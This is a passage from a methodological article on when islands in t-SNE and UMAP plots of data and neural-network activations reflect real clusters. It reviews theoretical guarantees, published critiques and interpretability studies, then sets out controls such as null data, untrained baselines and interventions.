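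The informal test by Draganov and Dohn gives a rough idea of how much a reader can learn from such pictures. Their colleagues picked the worst of four network snapshots about half the time. If their wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other three plots, a colleague's choice had a likelihood ratio of 3, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 75%.

A second plot usually adds less evidence than the first. If two plots were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.6, together they would raise a 50% probability to about 72%. But t-SNE and UMAP start from nearly the same neighbour relations, so a chance pattern in those relations is likely to appear in both plots.

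### Guarantees for clusters that exist

Several theorems give conditions under which t-SNE is guaranteed to show clusters. They apply to the 95% in the example, which is the chance that real clusters produce islands, but not to the 60% or the 5%.

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, restate two of these guarantees and check their conditions on data. The first, by Linderman and Steinerberger, requires that every two points i and j in the same cluster satisfy

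pᵢⱼ ≥ 1/(10nc),

where n is the number of points and c is the size of the cluster. If each point divided its affinity equally among the members of its cluster, every pair would get about 1/(nc), so the condition asks for a tenth of an equal share. If the layout also starts very small, and the step size and early exaggeration are suitable, each cluster's diameter on the page shrinks exponentially until it falls below a fixed limit.

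The condition applies to every pair of points in a cluster. Each digit in MNIST has about 7,000 images, and at a perplexity of 30 current programs keep only 90 neighbours for each image, so at least 97% of the pairs that share a digit have an affinity of exactly zero, which violates the condition. Yang and colleagues found violations in 92% of same-cluster pairs for two interlocking crescents, 48% for a small set of handwritten digits and 23% for photographs of 20 objects. Violations remained at perplexities from 5 to 500. The MNIST sample that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as a real-life example also violated the condition.

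The second guarantee, by Arora and colleagues, is about distances. Each cluster needs a squared distance b such that every point has at least 51% of its cluster within b. There must also be a constant γ for which

- no two points in the cluster have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and
- points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two b's.

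With 800 inputs and γ = 1, the squared distances between clusters must be at least 7.7 times b. These conditions suit round clusters in many dimensions, where most distances within a cluster are similar. They exclude long curved clusters and, unless γ is large, near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues tried values of γ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on seven datasets, and the separation condition failed every time. The condition is strict because one close pair from different clusters violates it.

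Cai and Ma later analysed the early exaggeration stage and linked it to spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian. This is consistent with the view that t-SNE draws the neighbour graph.

Because of the failed checks, the two guarantees do not cover these datasets, but t-SNE can still work on them. It separates the digits in MNIST, for example, even though MNIST violates the first condition. The more serious limitation is that the guarantees apply to data with real clusters, so they do not establish how often islands appear in data without them. For any dataset that meets the conditions, there are also impostor datasets with much weaker clusters that produce the same islands.

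### Islands in noise

In an online demonstration, Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 points drawn from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The plot showed striking clumps at a perplexity of 2 but not at 30.

The clumps come from the neighbour graph. If 500 points are scattered at random over a page and each is joined to its nearest neighbour, about 62% of them belong to a pair in which each point is the other's nearest neighbour. Each piece of the graph contains exactly one such pair, so the graph has about 155 pieces of roughly three points each. A program that draws this graph well will show clumps that reflect real neighbour relations in the sample, but a new sample would produce different clumps. With 15 neighbours per point, the graph of such data is normally connected, and separate islands are much less likely to appear by chance.

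So the rate of false islands depends heavily on a setting the analyst controls, and also on the size of the island. A group of hundreds of points at a perplexity of 30 is hard to explain as an accident of sampling, while a group not much larger than the neighbour count is suspect.

### Clusters that t-SNE does not show

A t-SNE plot can also fail to show clusters that are in the data. Yang and colleagues collected five large datasets with clusters, ranging from 58,000 space shuttle records with 9 columns to 11 million simulated particle collisions with 28. They counted a dataset as having clusters if, when they sorted its affinity matrix by cluster, the high affinities fell mostly into blocks along the diagonal. The researchers ran t-SNE for ten times the usual number of iterations, but three of the plots looked like a single diamond full of small groups, one looked like a ball, and the plot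 of the particle data looked like a hairball.

They then tried to fix this on the three smallest datasets. Neither perplexities from 10 to 150 nor different output kernels made the main clusters visible. Two better optimisers usually reached a lower loss, but the clusters stayed hidden. Stochastic cluster embedding, a method that Yang and other researchers had developed, did show the clusters, but its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than the layouts that hid them. Poor optimisation therefore did not explain why t-SNE hid the clusters.

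Yang and colleagues were looking for counter-examples, so their results are good evidence that failures happen, but not that they are common. They also report no runs with permanently stronger attraction, which merged small islands into larger groups when Böhm and colleagues tried it on other data. The many small groups in three of the plots may have been excess detail that stronger attraction would have removed.

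Plots sometimes fail to show real clusters, which makes both the presence and the absence of islands weaker evidence. If islands appear only 70% of the time when there are real clusters, and still appear 60% of the time when there are none, seeing islands raises a 50% probability of real clusters to only 54%, and seeing no islands lowers it to only 43%.

### The dispute over these plots

Biologists have debated this the longest. In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data severely, and that the plots are therefore counterproductive even for exploration. To make the point, they trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant plot was about as faithful to the data as the t-SNE and UMAP plots.

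A flat plot can't, in general, preserve all the distances in high-dimensional data. Suppose 800 points are all equally far apart, which is roughly what high-dimensional data with a lot of noise look like. In any layout on a page, the longest distance between two of these points is at least 27 times the shortest. This is because discs around the points, each with a radius of half the shortest distance, can't overlap, so the layout must be wide enough to hold them all. No choice of kernel or optimiser can avoid this distortion. Some pairs of points will look close and others far apart, although all the true distances are the same.

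In a 2025 review, de Bodt and colleagues respond to critics of these plots. McInnes, one of the group, co-created UMAP, and several others have developed or maintained related methods. The group compares the plots to microscopes, which reveal things nobody thought to look for. Their examples include clusters of retracted papers in a map of abstracts, duplicated samples and wrong labels. They also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although these too involve subjective choices and force every point into a discrete group.

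Other methods can be worse than t-SNE and UMAP at showing clusters. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two principal components captured 6.6% of the variance and produced a blur, and multidimensional scaling did no better. t-SNE and UMAP showed islands for topics such as video games and mathematics. De Bodt and colleagues note that the colours in the figure came from clustering the UMAP plot, so they had to match its islands. The evidence that the islands reflect structure in the data is that paragraphs in the same island shared a topic.

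The review concedes that a plot can wrongly suggest clusters. In a plot of human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may land inside one cluster instead of between two. In data on developing brain tissue, t-SNE emphasised separate groups and hid the continuous course of development. The review advises against using a plot to support "definitive scientific statements about the data" and against interpreting the distances between clusters.

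The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. Neither would accept a plot alone as proof of a claim about the data. They differ on whether a plot is a good place to look for ideas, and the defenders have the better argument there, provided someone tests the ideas. An idea that is right 61% of the time is well worth an easy test, but it becomes harmful when a paper presents it as a finding.

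### Four uses in interpretability

Recent work on language models includes some careful uses of these plots and some careless ones.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted a table with 260,000 rows, one for each token in context, and 16 columns, one for each attention head of a small two-layer model. The entries are susceptibilities rather than activations. Each one measures how the loss on that token, relative to the average, varies with the overall loss under small perturbations of that head's weights.

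The UMAP plot shows a long, thin shape, which the paper calls a rainbow serpent, with different kinds of tokens in different regions. The paper claims that the shape thickens during training as the model forms its induction circuit, the heads that continue repeated sequences. It also claims to identify a new structure, a "spacing fin" of tokens that follow runs of spaces.

Principal component analysis also supports the thickening. The first two components hold 98% of the variance and correspond to the serpent's length and thickness. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 of training, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Earlier studies had located the circuit and dated its formation, so the UMAP plot only illustrated a known result.

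UMAP helped Wang and colleagues find the fin. A plot of the first three principal components does not show it as a separate structure, so they might never have looked for it otherwise. They followed it up well, varying the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissing anything that did not appear at every setting. They also averaged the susceptibilities of spacing tokens by the number of spaces before them, a check that doesn't involve UMAP. The fin appeared in all four training runs.

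The plot nevertheless exaggerates the fin's size. Wang and colleagues infer that the information separating the fin lies in the fourth component or beyond, and those components together hold 1.6% of the variance. In one run, a cluster of spacing tokens had broken away from the body by step 9,000 of about 50,000 and had partly rejoined it by step 17,500. A second run showed a similar break, but the other two did not, so such models don't always develop this way. The comparison across training does support the claim that the model learned the structure, since the tokens show little organisation by type at step 900. Nobody has altered the relevant heads and checked the predictions, so we don't yet know whether the model uses the structure to count spaces.

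In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) claim that language models arrange emotions much as psychologists do, by how pleasant and how intense they are. They asked two models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations for correct answers, about 19% of the total for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Mistral-7B. They trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between the two.

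Their main plots use multidimensional scaling. They rotated and rescaled each layout to match human ratings of the same emotions, then compared the fit with the fit after shuffling the labels. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant layers in each model. They also report that adding emotion directions to the activations shifts the tone of the generated text, which is evidence about whether the model uses those directions.

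Choi and Weber use UMAP only in an appendix, where it gave significant matches in 41 Gemma layers and 10 Mistral layers. These results add little because each point is a whole emotion, with only 20 for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, and the number of neighbours could be as high as 12. For Mistral, that is 12 out of a possible 15, so nearly every emotion is a neighbour of every other. The paper's conclusions would stand without the UMAP plots, although those conclusions describe only the minority of comments that the models classified correctly.

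**Argument structure in BERT.** Liu and Wu put more weight on t-SNE, writing that it "unequivocally" confirms the separation of the four constructions. Their own separation score reaches only about −0.072 at layer 4, where 0 means no separation and −1 means perfect separation. A t-SNE plot can show cleanly separated clusters even when the score is this weak, because the width of the gaps carries so little information.

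Their linear classifiers are better evidence. From layer 2 onward, the classifiers identified the construction with more than 90% accuracy on sentences held out of training. The colours in their scaling plot still overlapped at layer 2, so the plot did not show information that a simple classifier could find.

The t-SNE plot also showed smaller groups within the constructions. In their results section, Liu and Wu suggest that the split among ditransitive sentences may reflect classes of verbs, but their discussion states that the groups correspond to verbs like "give" and verbs like "tell". They report no verb labels and no test of this in the original 768 dimensions. The plot is weakest as evidence for this kind of claim, because the number of small groups changes with the kernel, the perplexity and the length of the run.

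They also describe no comparison with an untrained BERT or with the words alone. They found the sentences by searching for particular sequences of parts of speech, such as a verb, a noun and then an adjective for the resultative construction. The four groups therefore differed in surface form from the start, and both the islands and the classifiers' results could reflect that difference rather than an abstract construction.

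**Mental-state gradients.** In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) wrote or collected 636 short sentences and scored them from −5 (despair, self-blame) to 5 (compassion, peace). Zhao claims that five language-model representations arrange the sentences along this scale. UMAP plots coloured by score show a gradient from low to high.

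Linear models predicted between 63% and 79% of the variance in the scores of held-out sentences, and none of 200 runs with shuffled scores did as well. A model that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs predicted 44%. This comparison bears on the claim about learning because it gives an idea of how much of the gradient comes from vocabulary. Vocabulary evidently accounts for much of it, since sentences at the high end tend to use reflective language.

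Zhao also removed the direction most closely aligned with the score. Prediction fell from 79% to 50% in one model and from 78% to 27% in another. These drops show where the information lies, but not that a model uses it, because Zhao edited the stored vectors and did not measure the effect on a model's output. UMAP illustrated a pattern that the other tests had already established. The removed direction holds less than 5% of the variance in every model, so this is another case in which a prominent visual pattern reflects a small part of the data.

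### The review of 136 papers

For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all omitted the settings.

From earlier experiments and user studies, they rated which tasks suit which methods:

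| Task | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and multidimensional scaling |
|---|---|---|
| finding neighbours, outliers or clusters | suitable | less suitable |
| judging distances between points or clusters | unsuitable | suitable |
| judging how dense clusters are | unsuitable | suitable |
| judging how well labelled classes separate | unsuitable | suitable |

By this standard, researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP for the wrong tasks, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Such misuse continued in papers published after two widely read guides to the methods. About half of the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were also unsuitable.

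The last row of the table is the most relevant to neural activations. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers often judge class separation to explain how a trained model tells classes apart, which is the usual purpose of a coloured plot of activations. t-SNE and UMAP can show how much the classes mix, but they exaggerate the distance between them.

The ratings in the first row are based on user studies in which people found clusters more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP than with the alternatives. These studies compare the methods, but they don't establish how often the plots show clusters in data that has none. The rating for outliers is also hard to reconcile with the proof by Bergam and colleagues that t-SNE limits how far any point can appear from the rest.

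Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use the plots. Eight said they adjust the settings by hand to get a picture that is easy to interpret or pleasing, often one with well-separated groups. Three chose UMAP because they expected reviewers to object to anything else. The sample is small, and only some of the 12 work in machine learning, but adjusting the settings this way weakens the evidence a plot provides. Suppose a single run has a 5% chance of showing islands when the data has no clusters. If an analyst tries ten settings and publishes the best picture, and the runs are independent, the chance rises to 40%. If the data was equally likely to have clusters or not, and real clusters always produce islands, then islands in the published plot make real clusters 71% likely, compared with 95% for a single run. Real runs share their data and most of their method, so the chance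 of false islands would normally rise less, but a reader who sees only the published plot can't tell how many others the analyst tried.

### Does the kernel make the clusters weak evidence?

According to one argument, islands in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are weak evidence of clusters because each method's objective assumes a kernel that favours islands.

UMAP and t-SNE each assume an output kernel that doesn't depend on the activations, and its heavy tails help create the gaps between clusters. But every method assumes something before it is applied to data, including PCA, which assumes a linear kernel. An assumption weakens a plot as evidence for a claim only if it makes the plot likely even when the claim is false, so its effect depends on the claim.

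| Claim read from the plot | Chance of the same picture if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| inputs with the same label are mostly neighbours | very low, if the researcher chose the labels in advance |
| wide gaps separate the groups | high, because weak clusters can give the same plot |
| the layer has this exact number of groups | high, because the number changes with the settings |
| training produced the groups | depends on the inputs and the architecture |
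| the network uses the groups | depends on the rest of the network |

A kernel with a heavier tail widens the gaps between clusters and splits the islands even when the activations stay the same, so the size and number of clusters in a plot partly reflect the kernel. This problem is worst for unlabelled islands, because nothing outside the plot confirms that their members belong together.

The argument fails for the first claim. The kernel contains no information about which sentences are ditransitive or which images show a 4, and the program isn't given the labels. If an island contains almost only one kind of input, the activations for those inputs must have been near one another. Changing the kernel can't sort 800 sentences by grammar, though it can split the group or move it.

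The kernel also matters less than the argument implies. On MNIST, the neighbour graph gave digit clusters even with a linear kernel, while a Cauchy kernel without the graph did not give a plot like UMAP's. Building the graph discards most of the information about cluster strength before the output kernel is used. The MAP derivation does not strengthen the argument, because t-SNE's published formula has included the Cauchy kernel since 2008 and the derivation adds no prior in favour of clusters.

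The kernel hardly matters for the last two claims in the table, because we could not determine whether they are true even from a plot that showed all 768 dimensions without distortion.

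## Controls that separate clusters in the data from effects of the method

A researcher who finds islands in a plot of activations can repeat the work with one thing changed. Each change tests something different.

| Control | Held fixed | Varied | Claim it tests | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| null data | every step from data to plot | the activations | the activations are clustered | clusters that are real but weak, or that reflect something other than the label |
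| redrawing | neighbour graph | kernel, repulsion, start, seed | the activations are clustered (only as a check on the drawing) | faults in the graph |
| measures on Y | activations | labels, shuffled for comparison | the activations are clustered | clusters inherited from the inputs |
| untrained network, raw inputs | inputs and later steps | weights | training produced the clusters | clusters that the network ignores |
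| held-out prediction | activations and classifier | inputs | the information is present | information that the network ignores |
| intervention | input and weights | activations | the network uses the clusters | effects of other features that changed too |

### Null data through the same steps

A clustering program will divide almost any data into groups, and the groups usually get a positive silhouette score. Cutting a single bell curve at its mean gives two halves with a score of 0.55, although the curve has one peak and no gap. To interpret a score, a researcher can generate many datasets without clusters, put each through the same steps as the activations, and count how many score at least as high.

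Two kinds of null data are common. The Gaussian null draws each input's activations from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance between units as the real activations. (In the MAP reading, the Gaussian draws are the units instead of the inputs.) The permutation null shuffles each column of Y separately, so each unit keeps the same values but in a different order across inputs.

| | Gaussian null | Permutation null |
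|---|---|---|
| keeps | variances and correlations of the units | the full histogram of each unit |
| destroys | skew, gaps and spikes at zero | all relations between units |
| if the data differ from this null alone | the units may just be skewed or sparse | the units may just be correlated |

*Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) shows how such tests can overturn a result. In July 2026, Contreras described 619 khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, by 27 features such as cord length and number of colours, and found three clusters in a UMAP plot with a silhouette score of 0.769. After Steven Fazzio publicly audited the code and its interpretation, a November revision added 1,000 simulations of each null, with silhouette scores for both the plot and the original features.

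The khipu clusters stood out from the Gaussian data, but in the original features they did not stand out from the permuted data, in either the whole collection or a cleaner subset. The one exception depended on records from a single contributor account. Contreras now concludes that the clusters reflect who recorded each khipu and how completely, not how its makers built it.

Skewed features can produce this pair of results. Many of the khipu features are counts, and the July version filled missing entries with zeros. Gaussian data cannot reproduce these repeated zeros, so it lacks any grouping they create. Permuted data keeps the same number of zeros in each column, so it can still show such grouping.

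Sparse activations have the same problem. Suppose three independent units are each at zero for 90% of inputs and near 10 for the rest. All three are off for about 73% of inputs, and each is the only one on for about 8%, so the inputs form clearly separated groups. The matched Gaussian is a single cloud, while the permuted data has the same groups in nearly the same sizes. The groups are real, but a histogram of each unit would have revealed them, and they are not evidence that several units jointly encode a category. The output of a sparse autoencoder is mostly zeros, so a difference from the Gaussian null is, by itself, very weak evidence of joint encoding.

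In an ordinary dense layer, a difference from the permutation null is weak evidence of clusters because the units are correlated. Shuffling removes the correlations and makes all inputs nearly equidistant, so even a single stretched cloud will look different from its shuffled copy. A stricter null approximately preserves both the correlations and each unit's distribution of values. To build it, one draws samples from the matched Gaussian, then replaces each unit's values with the observed ones in the same rank order.

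All of these nulls assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so a plot of many tokens from a few passages may differ from every null only because the tokens group by passage. A null test on the plot also can't measure how strong the clusters are, because an impostor dataset would get the same result as the original.

### Redrawing the same graph

To isolate the effect of the kernel or repulsion weight, a researcher can compute the neighbour graph once and redraw it with different settings, but this works only if every run begins from the same layout. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study a setting that reweights the graph's edges before t-SNE draws them. All runs in a comparison shared the input graph, starting coordinates, seed and optimiser settings. With random starts, a point's typical movement between aligned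 layouts of the same graph was still roughly 17–27% of the typical distance from the centre. A researcher who changed the kernel and the start together could easily mistake that movement for an effect of the kernel.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend varying the number of neighbours and the balance of attraction and repulsion, since different values show different aspects of the data. They recommend usually leaving the optimiser's technical settings at their defaults.

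UMAP results can differ between machines even when the seed is fixed. In a companion paper from October 2026, also called *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, Contreras ran the same code on two machines, using the same data from 369 khipus that one researcher had catalogued. The silhouette score was 0.474 on the first machine and 0.527 on the second. The share of Gaussian null datasets that scored at least as high was 6% on the first and 0% on the second. Installing the second machine's package versions separately still gave the first machine's result, so Contreras suspects that UMAP's parallel optimisation caused the difference and treats the clusters as neither proven nor disproven.

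Part of the disagreement between the two tests could be due to chance. The second machine ran only 30 simulations, and if the true rate is 6%, there is a 16% chance that none of the 30 would reach the observed score. Chance in these simulations can't explain the difference between the silhouette scores.

If an island survives every redrawing, it comes from the graph. We then have to check whether the graph represents the activations well.

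### Measures and tests in activation space

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, by van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), offers a way to check the neighbour graph before drawing it. For each point, precision is the share of its edge weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall is the share of all points with that label that are neighbours of the point. A drawing can't be expected to separate labels that are mixed in the graph, but if the graph groups them well and the plot doesn't, the problem comes from the drawing step.

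For the 800 sentences in Liu and Wu's study, shuffled labels would give a precision of about 25%, so a precision of 90% would be strong evidence that sentences with the same construction are neighbours. Recall is harder to judge because a sentence joined to 90 others can have a recall of at most 45%, since 199 others share its construction. Both measures need labels, and neither shows how wide the gaps between clusters are.

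The silhouette score on Y does measure the gaps. The 2026 paper *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* follows good practice by reporting cluster scores in the original space and repeating them in the t-SNE plot only "for descriptive comparison". The scores were near zero before the researchers fine-tuned their networks to detect disease and much higher afterwards.

When islands in a plot have no labels, *DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) tests whether a gap between them is also in the original data. It builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the data points. The user marks two groups in the plot, and the program counts the paths in the tree that cross from one to the other. It then compares this count with simulations in which both groups belong to one cluster with a single peak. Some single-peaked shapes are thin at the boundary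 the user drew, so the simulations use the shape that should produce the fewest crossings. This makes the test less likely to mistake one cluster for two.

The tree depends only on the rank order of the distances, so an impostor dataset would have the same tree and the same number of crossings. A low count is therefore evidence that a gap exists, but it does not show how wide the gap is.

A more common mistake is to find groups in the data and then test whether the same data differ between the groups. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) calls such data "double-dipped". If you split 200 draws from a single bell curve at the mean, a t-test between the halves gives a t-value of about 19, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a difference. The July version of the khipu paper, for example, reports that a measure of cord twist differed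 between two clusters with p ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷⁶, but twist was among the features used to form the clusters.

A valid test of the difference between groups uses labels chosen in advance, a measurement that wasn't used to form the groups, or null data put through the same search. Holding out half the inputs isn't enough, because splitting that half at the same point produces the same difference.

### Reliability scores and newer methods

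Two widely used scores, trustworthiness and continuity, compare neighbours in the plot with neighbours in the data. Trustworthiness falls when the plot puts points together that were not neighbours in the data, and continuity falls when it separates points that were neighbours in the data. Takaeda (2026), in *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, argues that these scores favour t-SNE and UMAP because both methods are built to preserve neighbours. Takaeda's employer sells a rival method, one of the eight in the benchmark, but anyone can check the argument using an example of four data points.

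Scores based on the rank order of distances can be perfect even when a plot exaggerates how tight the clusters are. If a method draws the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line at 0, 0.01, 10 and 10.01, every point keeps its neighbours in the same order, so trustworthiness and continuity are perfect, as is the rank correlation between all original and plotted distances. Yet the points in each pair are 100 times closer together, and the silhouette score rises from 0.90 to 0.999. In Takaeda's benchmark, the rank correlation was high even though one cluster was drawn about 93 times too small.

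Label-based versions of the two scores come closer to what a reader of a cluster plot needs. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) explains that they reward separation in the plot only when the groups are also separate in the original space.

Other scores are meant to identify points whose positions are unreliable. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, freeze a finished plot, add one new data point, and find the position that minimises the loss. They moved such a point from the centre of one Gaussian cloud to the centre of another that overlapped it. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its best position in the t-SNE plot jumped from one island to the other. An input halfway between two groups may therefore look like a clear member of one.

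Liu and colleagues' perturbation score measures how far a plotted point moves when its input changes moderately. A high score means that the point's place in an island is uncertain. They tested the score on features from an image network, using pictures of textures mixed with pictures from the ten classes the network was trained on. t-SNE placed some textures inside tight islands of deer, trucks and cars. A misplaced texture had a higher score than a genuine member of the same island about 75% of the time. A second score, the singularity score, is used to find small fragments and measures how much a point moves when its input changes very slightly. They recommend raising the perplexity until the highest singularity scores stop falling quickly.

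These scores assume that no single point affects the layout much. Liu and colleagues checked this on simulated and real data, where removing one of 1,000 to 5,000 points changed the layout by 3% to 7%. But the assumption fails for Bergam and colleagues' poison points, since a single one can erase both clusters in a t-SNE plot. The scores also assess the plot, not the network, so they can't show whether training produced a cluster.

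*EmbedOR*, a method by Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), changes the distances between points before drawing the plot. It gives each edge of the neighbour graph a curvature between −2 and 1, which is high when the two ends of the edge have the same neighbours and low when the edge is the only link between two groups of points. EmbedOR lengthens the low-curvature edges, then measures distance along the shortest path through the graph. Saidi and colleagues found that it broke up continuous regions much less often than t-SNE and UMAP. Its distances can also be used to find places where an existing plot has split a continuous region.

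The EmbedOR paper proves that, with high probability, points in the same piece of the data stay close under its new distance, while points in different pieces are at least a certain distance apart. The proof assumes the data consists of separate pieces, with gaps wider than the radius used to connect neighbours. The guaranteed minimum distance between pieces also grows with p, a setting the user chooses. By the paper's formula, raising p from 1 to 5 makes this minimum almost six times larger for the same data. EmbedOR may well be better at showing which points belong together, but the width of the gaps in its plots again depends partly on the user's choice of p.

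### Tuning until the picture looks good

Each extra setting gives an analyst another way to make the plot look better. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (2026), which uses a language model to adjust the settings, warns that a "good looking" plot may contain artificial clusters and false neighbours. Using the usual defaults does not prevent misleading plots either. In *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, Lin and Fukuyama (2023) find that commonly recommended values for perplexity and the number of neighbours are too small, so the plots reproduce noise as well as signal.

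Choosing settings by a score instead of by eye can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues used their singularity score to choose the perplexity, which improved several measures of clustering on simulated data with real clusters. But if the data has no clusters, choosing the setting with the best silhouette score selects the plot whose false clusters look most separated.

An analyst who tunes the settings on the real data can tune them the same way on the null data. If the published plot is the best of ten made with different settings, the fair comparison is with the best of ten for each null dataset. Fixing the settings in advance is simpler, and publishing every plot lets readers judge the results.

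### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A random layer tends to keep similar inputs similar, as the wide-network limit implies. To attribute a cluster to training, we therefore need to know how much of it existed before training. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) compared activations from before and after training for two sets of digit images, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They plotted 2,000 test images with t-SNE and recorded how many of each image's six nearest neighbours in the plot showed the same digit.

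| Data plotted | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| raw images | 89.1% | no figure |
| last hidden layer, untrained | 83.8% | 20.9% |
| last hidden layer, trained | 98.4% | 67.0% |

Rauber and colleagues expected the untrained network to separate the MNIST digits much worse than the raw images did, and were surprised by how well it separated them. Training reduced the share of neighbours with a different digit from 16% to under 2%, but someone who saw only the trained network's plot would credit training with clusters that mostly existed before it. On SVHN, the share of neighbours with the same digit in the untrained network was not far above the roughly 10% expected by chance, so training produced most of the grouping.

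The two datasets lead to opposite conclusions from similar-looking evidence, so the comparison is worth running each time. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) found that raw MNIST images already cluster by digit in a UMAP-based map, but without the smaller groups within each digit that appear for trained networks.

Comparing plots by eye can miss structure in the untrained network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) plots a small network's activations for cats and cars before and after training, and describes the untrained plot as having "no visible structure". In that plot, a point's nearest neighbour has the same label about 62% of the time, compared with 78% after training. Chance would give 50% because the two classes are equally common, so the untrained network already had over 40% of the trained network's advantage over chance.

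There are several ways to make a network untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried three on the Pythia language models:

- the original weights from before training
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same random weights, but with the trained word vectors left in place

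The original weights give the most direct comparison of before and after training. Matching the mean and variance of the trained weights removes differences due only to their size. Keeping the trained word vectors separates what later layers learned from what the model learned about individual words.

Heap and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, but their result is also a reason for caution with plots. In many settings, a language model could explain the features from random networks about as well as those from trained ones. Features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Features tied to a single word could also explain the "way" island in BERT.

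The inputs should also be ones the network didn't see in training. In the 2021 paper *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning*, networks trained on randomly assigned labels still formed distinct t-SNE clusters of their training images that matched those labels. Training had produced the clusters, but only because the networks memorised the labels. Rauber and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in a convolutional network trained on SVHN, where 94% of neighbours shared a digit for training images and 85% for test images.

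### Held-out prediction and interventions

A classifier that predicts labels from activations should also be tested on new inputs. If there are no more inputs than units, a linear classifier can usually separate any labels, including random ones. For example, *Function Preserving Projection for Scalable Exploration of High-Dimensional Data* (2019) finds a two-dimensional projection that separates the classes of 801 tissue samples with 20,531 measurements each, but the separation disappears on held-out samples.

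Predicting the network's behaviour instead of the labels comes closer to showing that the network uses the information in a layer. Rauber and colleagues found that the network often misclassified images that lay among another class in the plot, such as a 3 that it classified as a 5. But the network computes its output directly from the last hidden layer's activations, so some agreement between that layer's plot and the output is almost guaranteed.

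Interventions directly test whether the network uses the structure a plot shows. Damrich and Hamprecht advise researchers to confirm experimentally anything they find with UMAP. An experiment can change the network's inputs, units or activations.

Changing the inputs helps to identify what a cluster represents. In Rauber and colleagues' plots of SVHN, each digit formed two islands, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They converted the images to outlines, which removes this distinction, and retrained the networks. The double islands disappeared, and accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points in a fully connected network and 0.65 in a convolutional one. This is strong evidence about what the islands were, but because the networks were new, it doesn't show how the original ones used the distinction. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*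 changes the input without retraining the network, and uses a map of activations to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change the classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

Switching off units shows whether the network needs them. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) combines this test with UMAP plots of activations, colouring each unit by how much accuracy changes without it. Accuracy can also drop because the damage was general, so the drop has to be larger for the category in question than for others.

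The most direct way to test whether a network uses the distinction between two clusters is to take an input from one, shift its activations toward the other by the difference between the cluster averages, and run the rest of the network. If the network uses the distinction, its output should become more like the output for the other cluster. Adding a random vector of the same length serves as a control, because any large change to the activations may affect the output. Even if only the cluster difference has the expected effect, the cause may be a feature nobody had in mind, because that difference includes everything that distinguishes the two groups.

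### An invented example

Suppose a researcher records the activations of one layer of a chatbot on 1,000 requests ("Could you please close the file?") and 1,000 orders ("Close the file."), none of which were in the chatbot's training data. The UMAP plot shows one island of requests, one of orders, and a small third island, also of orders. The researcher wants to report that the model has learned the concept of politeness. The numbers in this example are made up.

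| Control | Outcome | What it would justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 null datasets of each kind | silhouette in the plot is 0.70; the highest null scores are 0.52 (Gaussian) and 0.49 (permuted) | The layer has structure that neither correlated units nor skewed units explain alone. |
| same graph, 3 kernels × 10 starts | two main islands in all 30 runs; gap varies fourfold; third island in 4 runs | The two main groups do not depend on these choices. Nothing about the gap or the third island. |
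| measures on Y | 91% of the 15 nearest neighbours share a label (50% with shuffled labels); silhouette is 0.06 | Requests are mostly near requests and orders near orders, but the groups are barely separated. |
| raw word counts, untrained network | 74% and 70% of neighbours share a label | Training strengthened the grouping, but about half of it was there before. |
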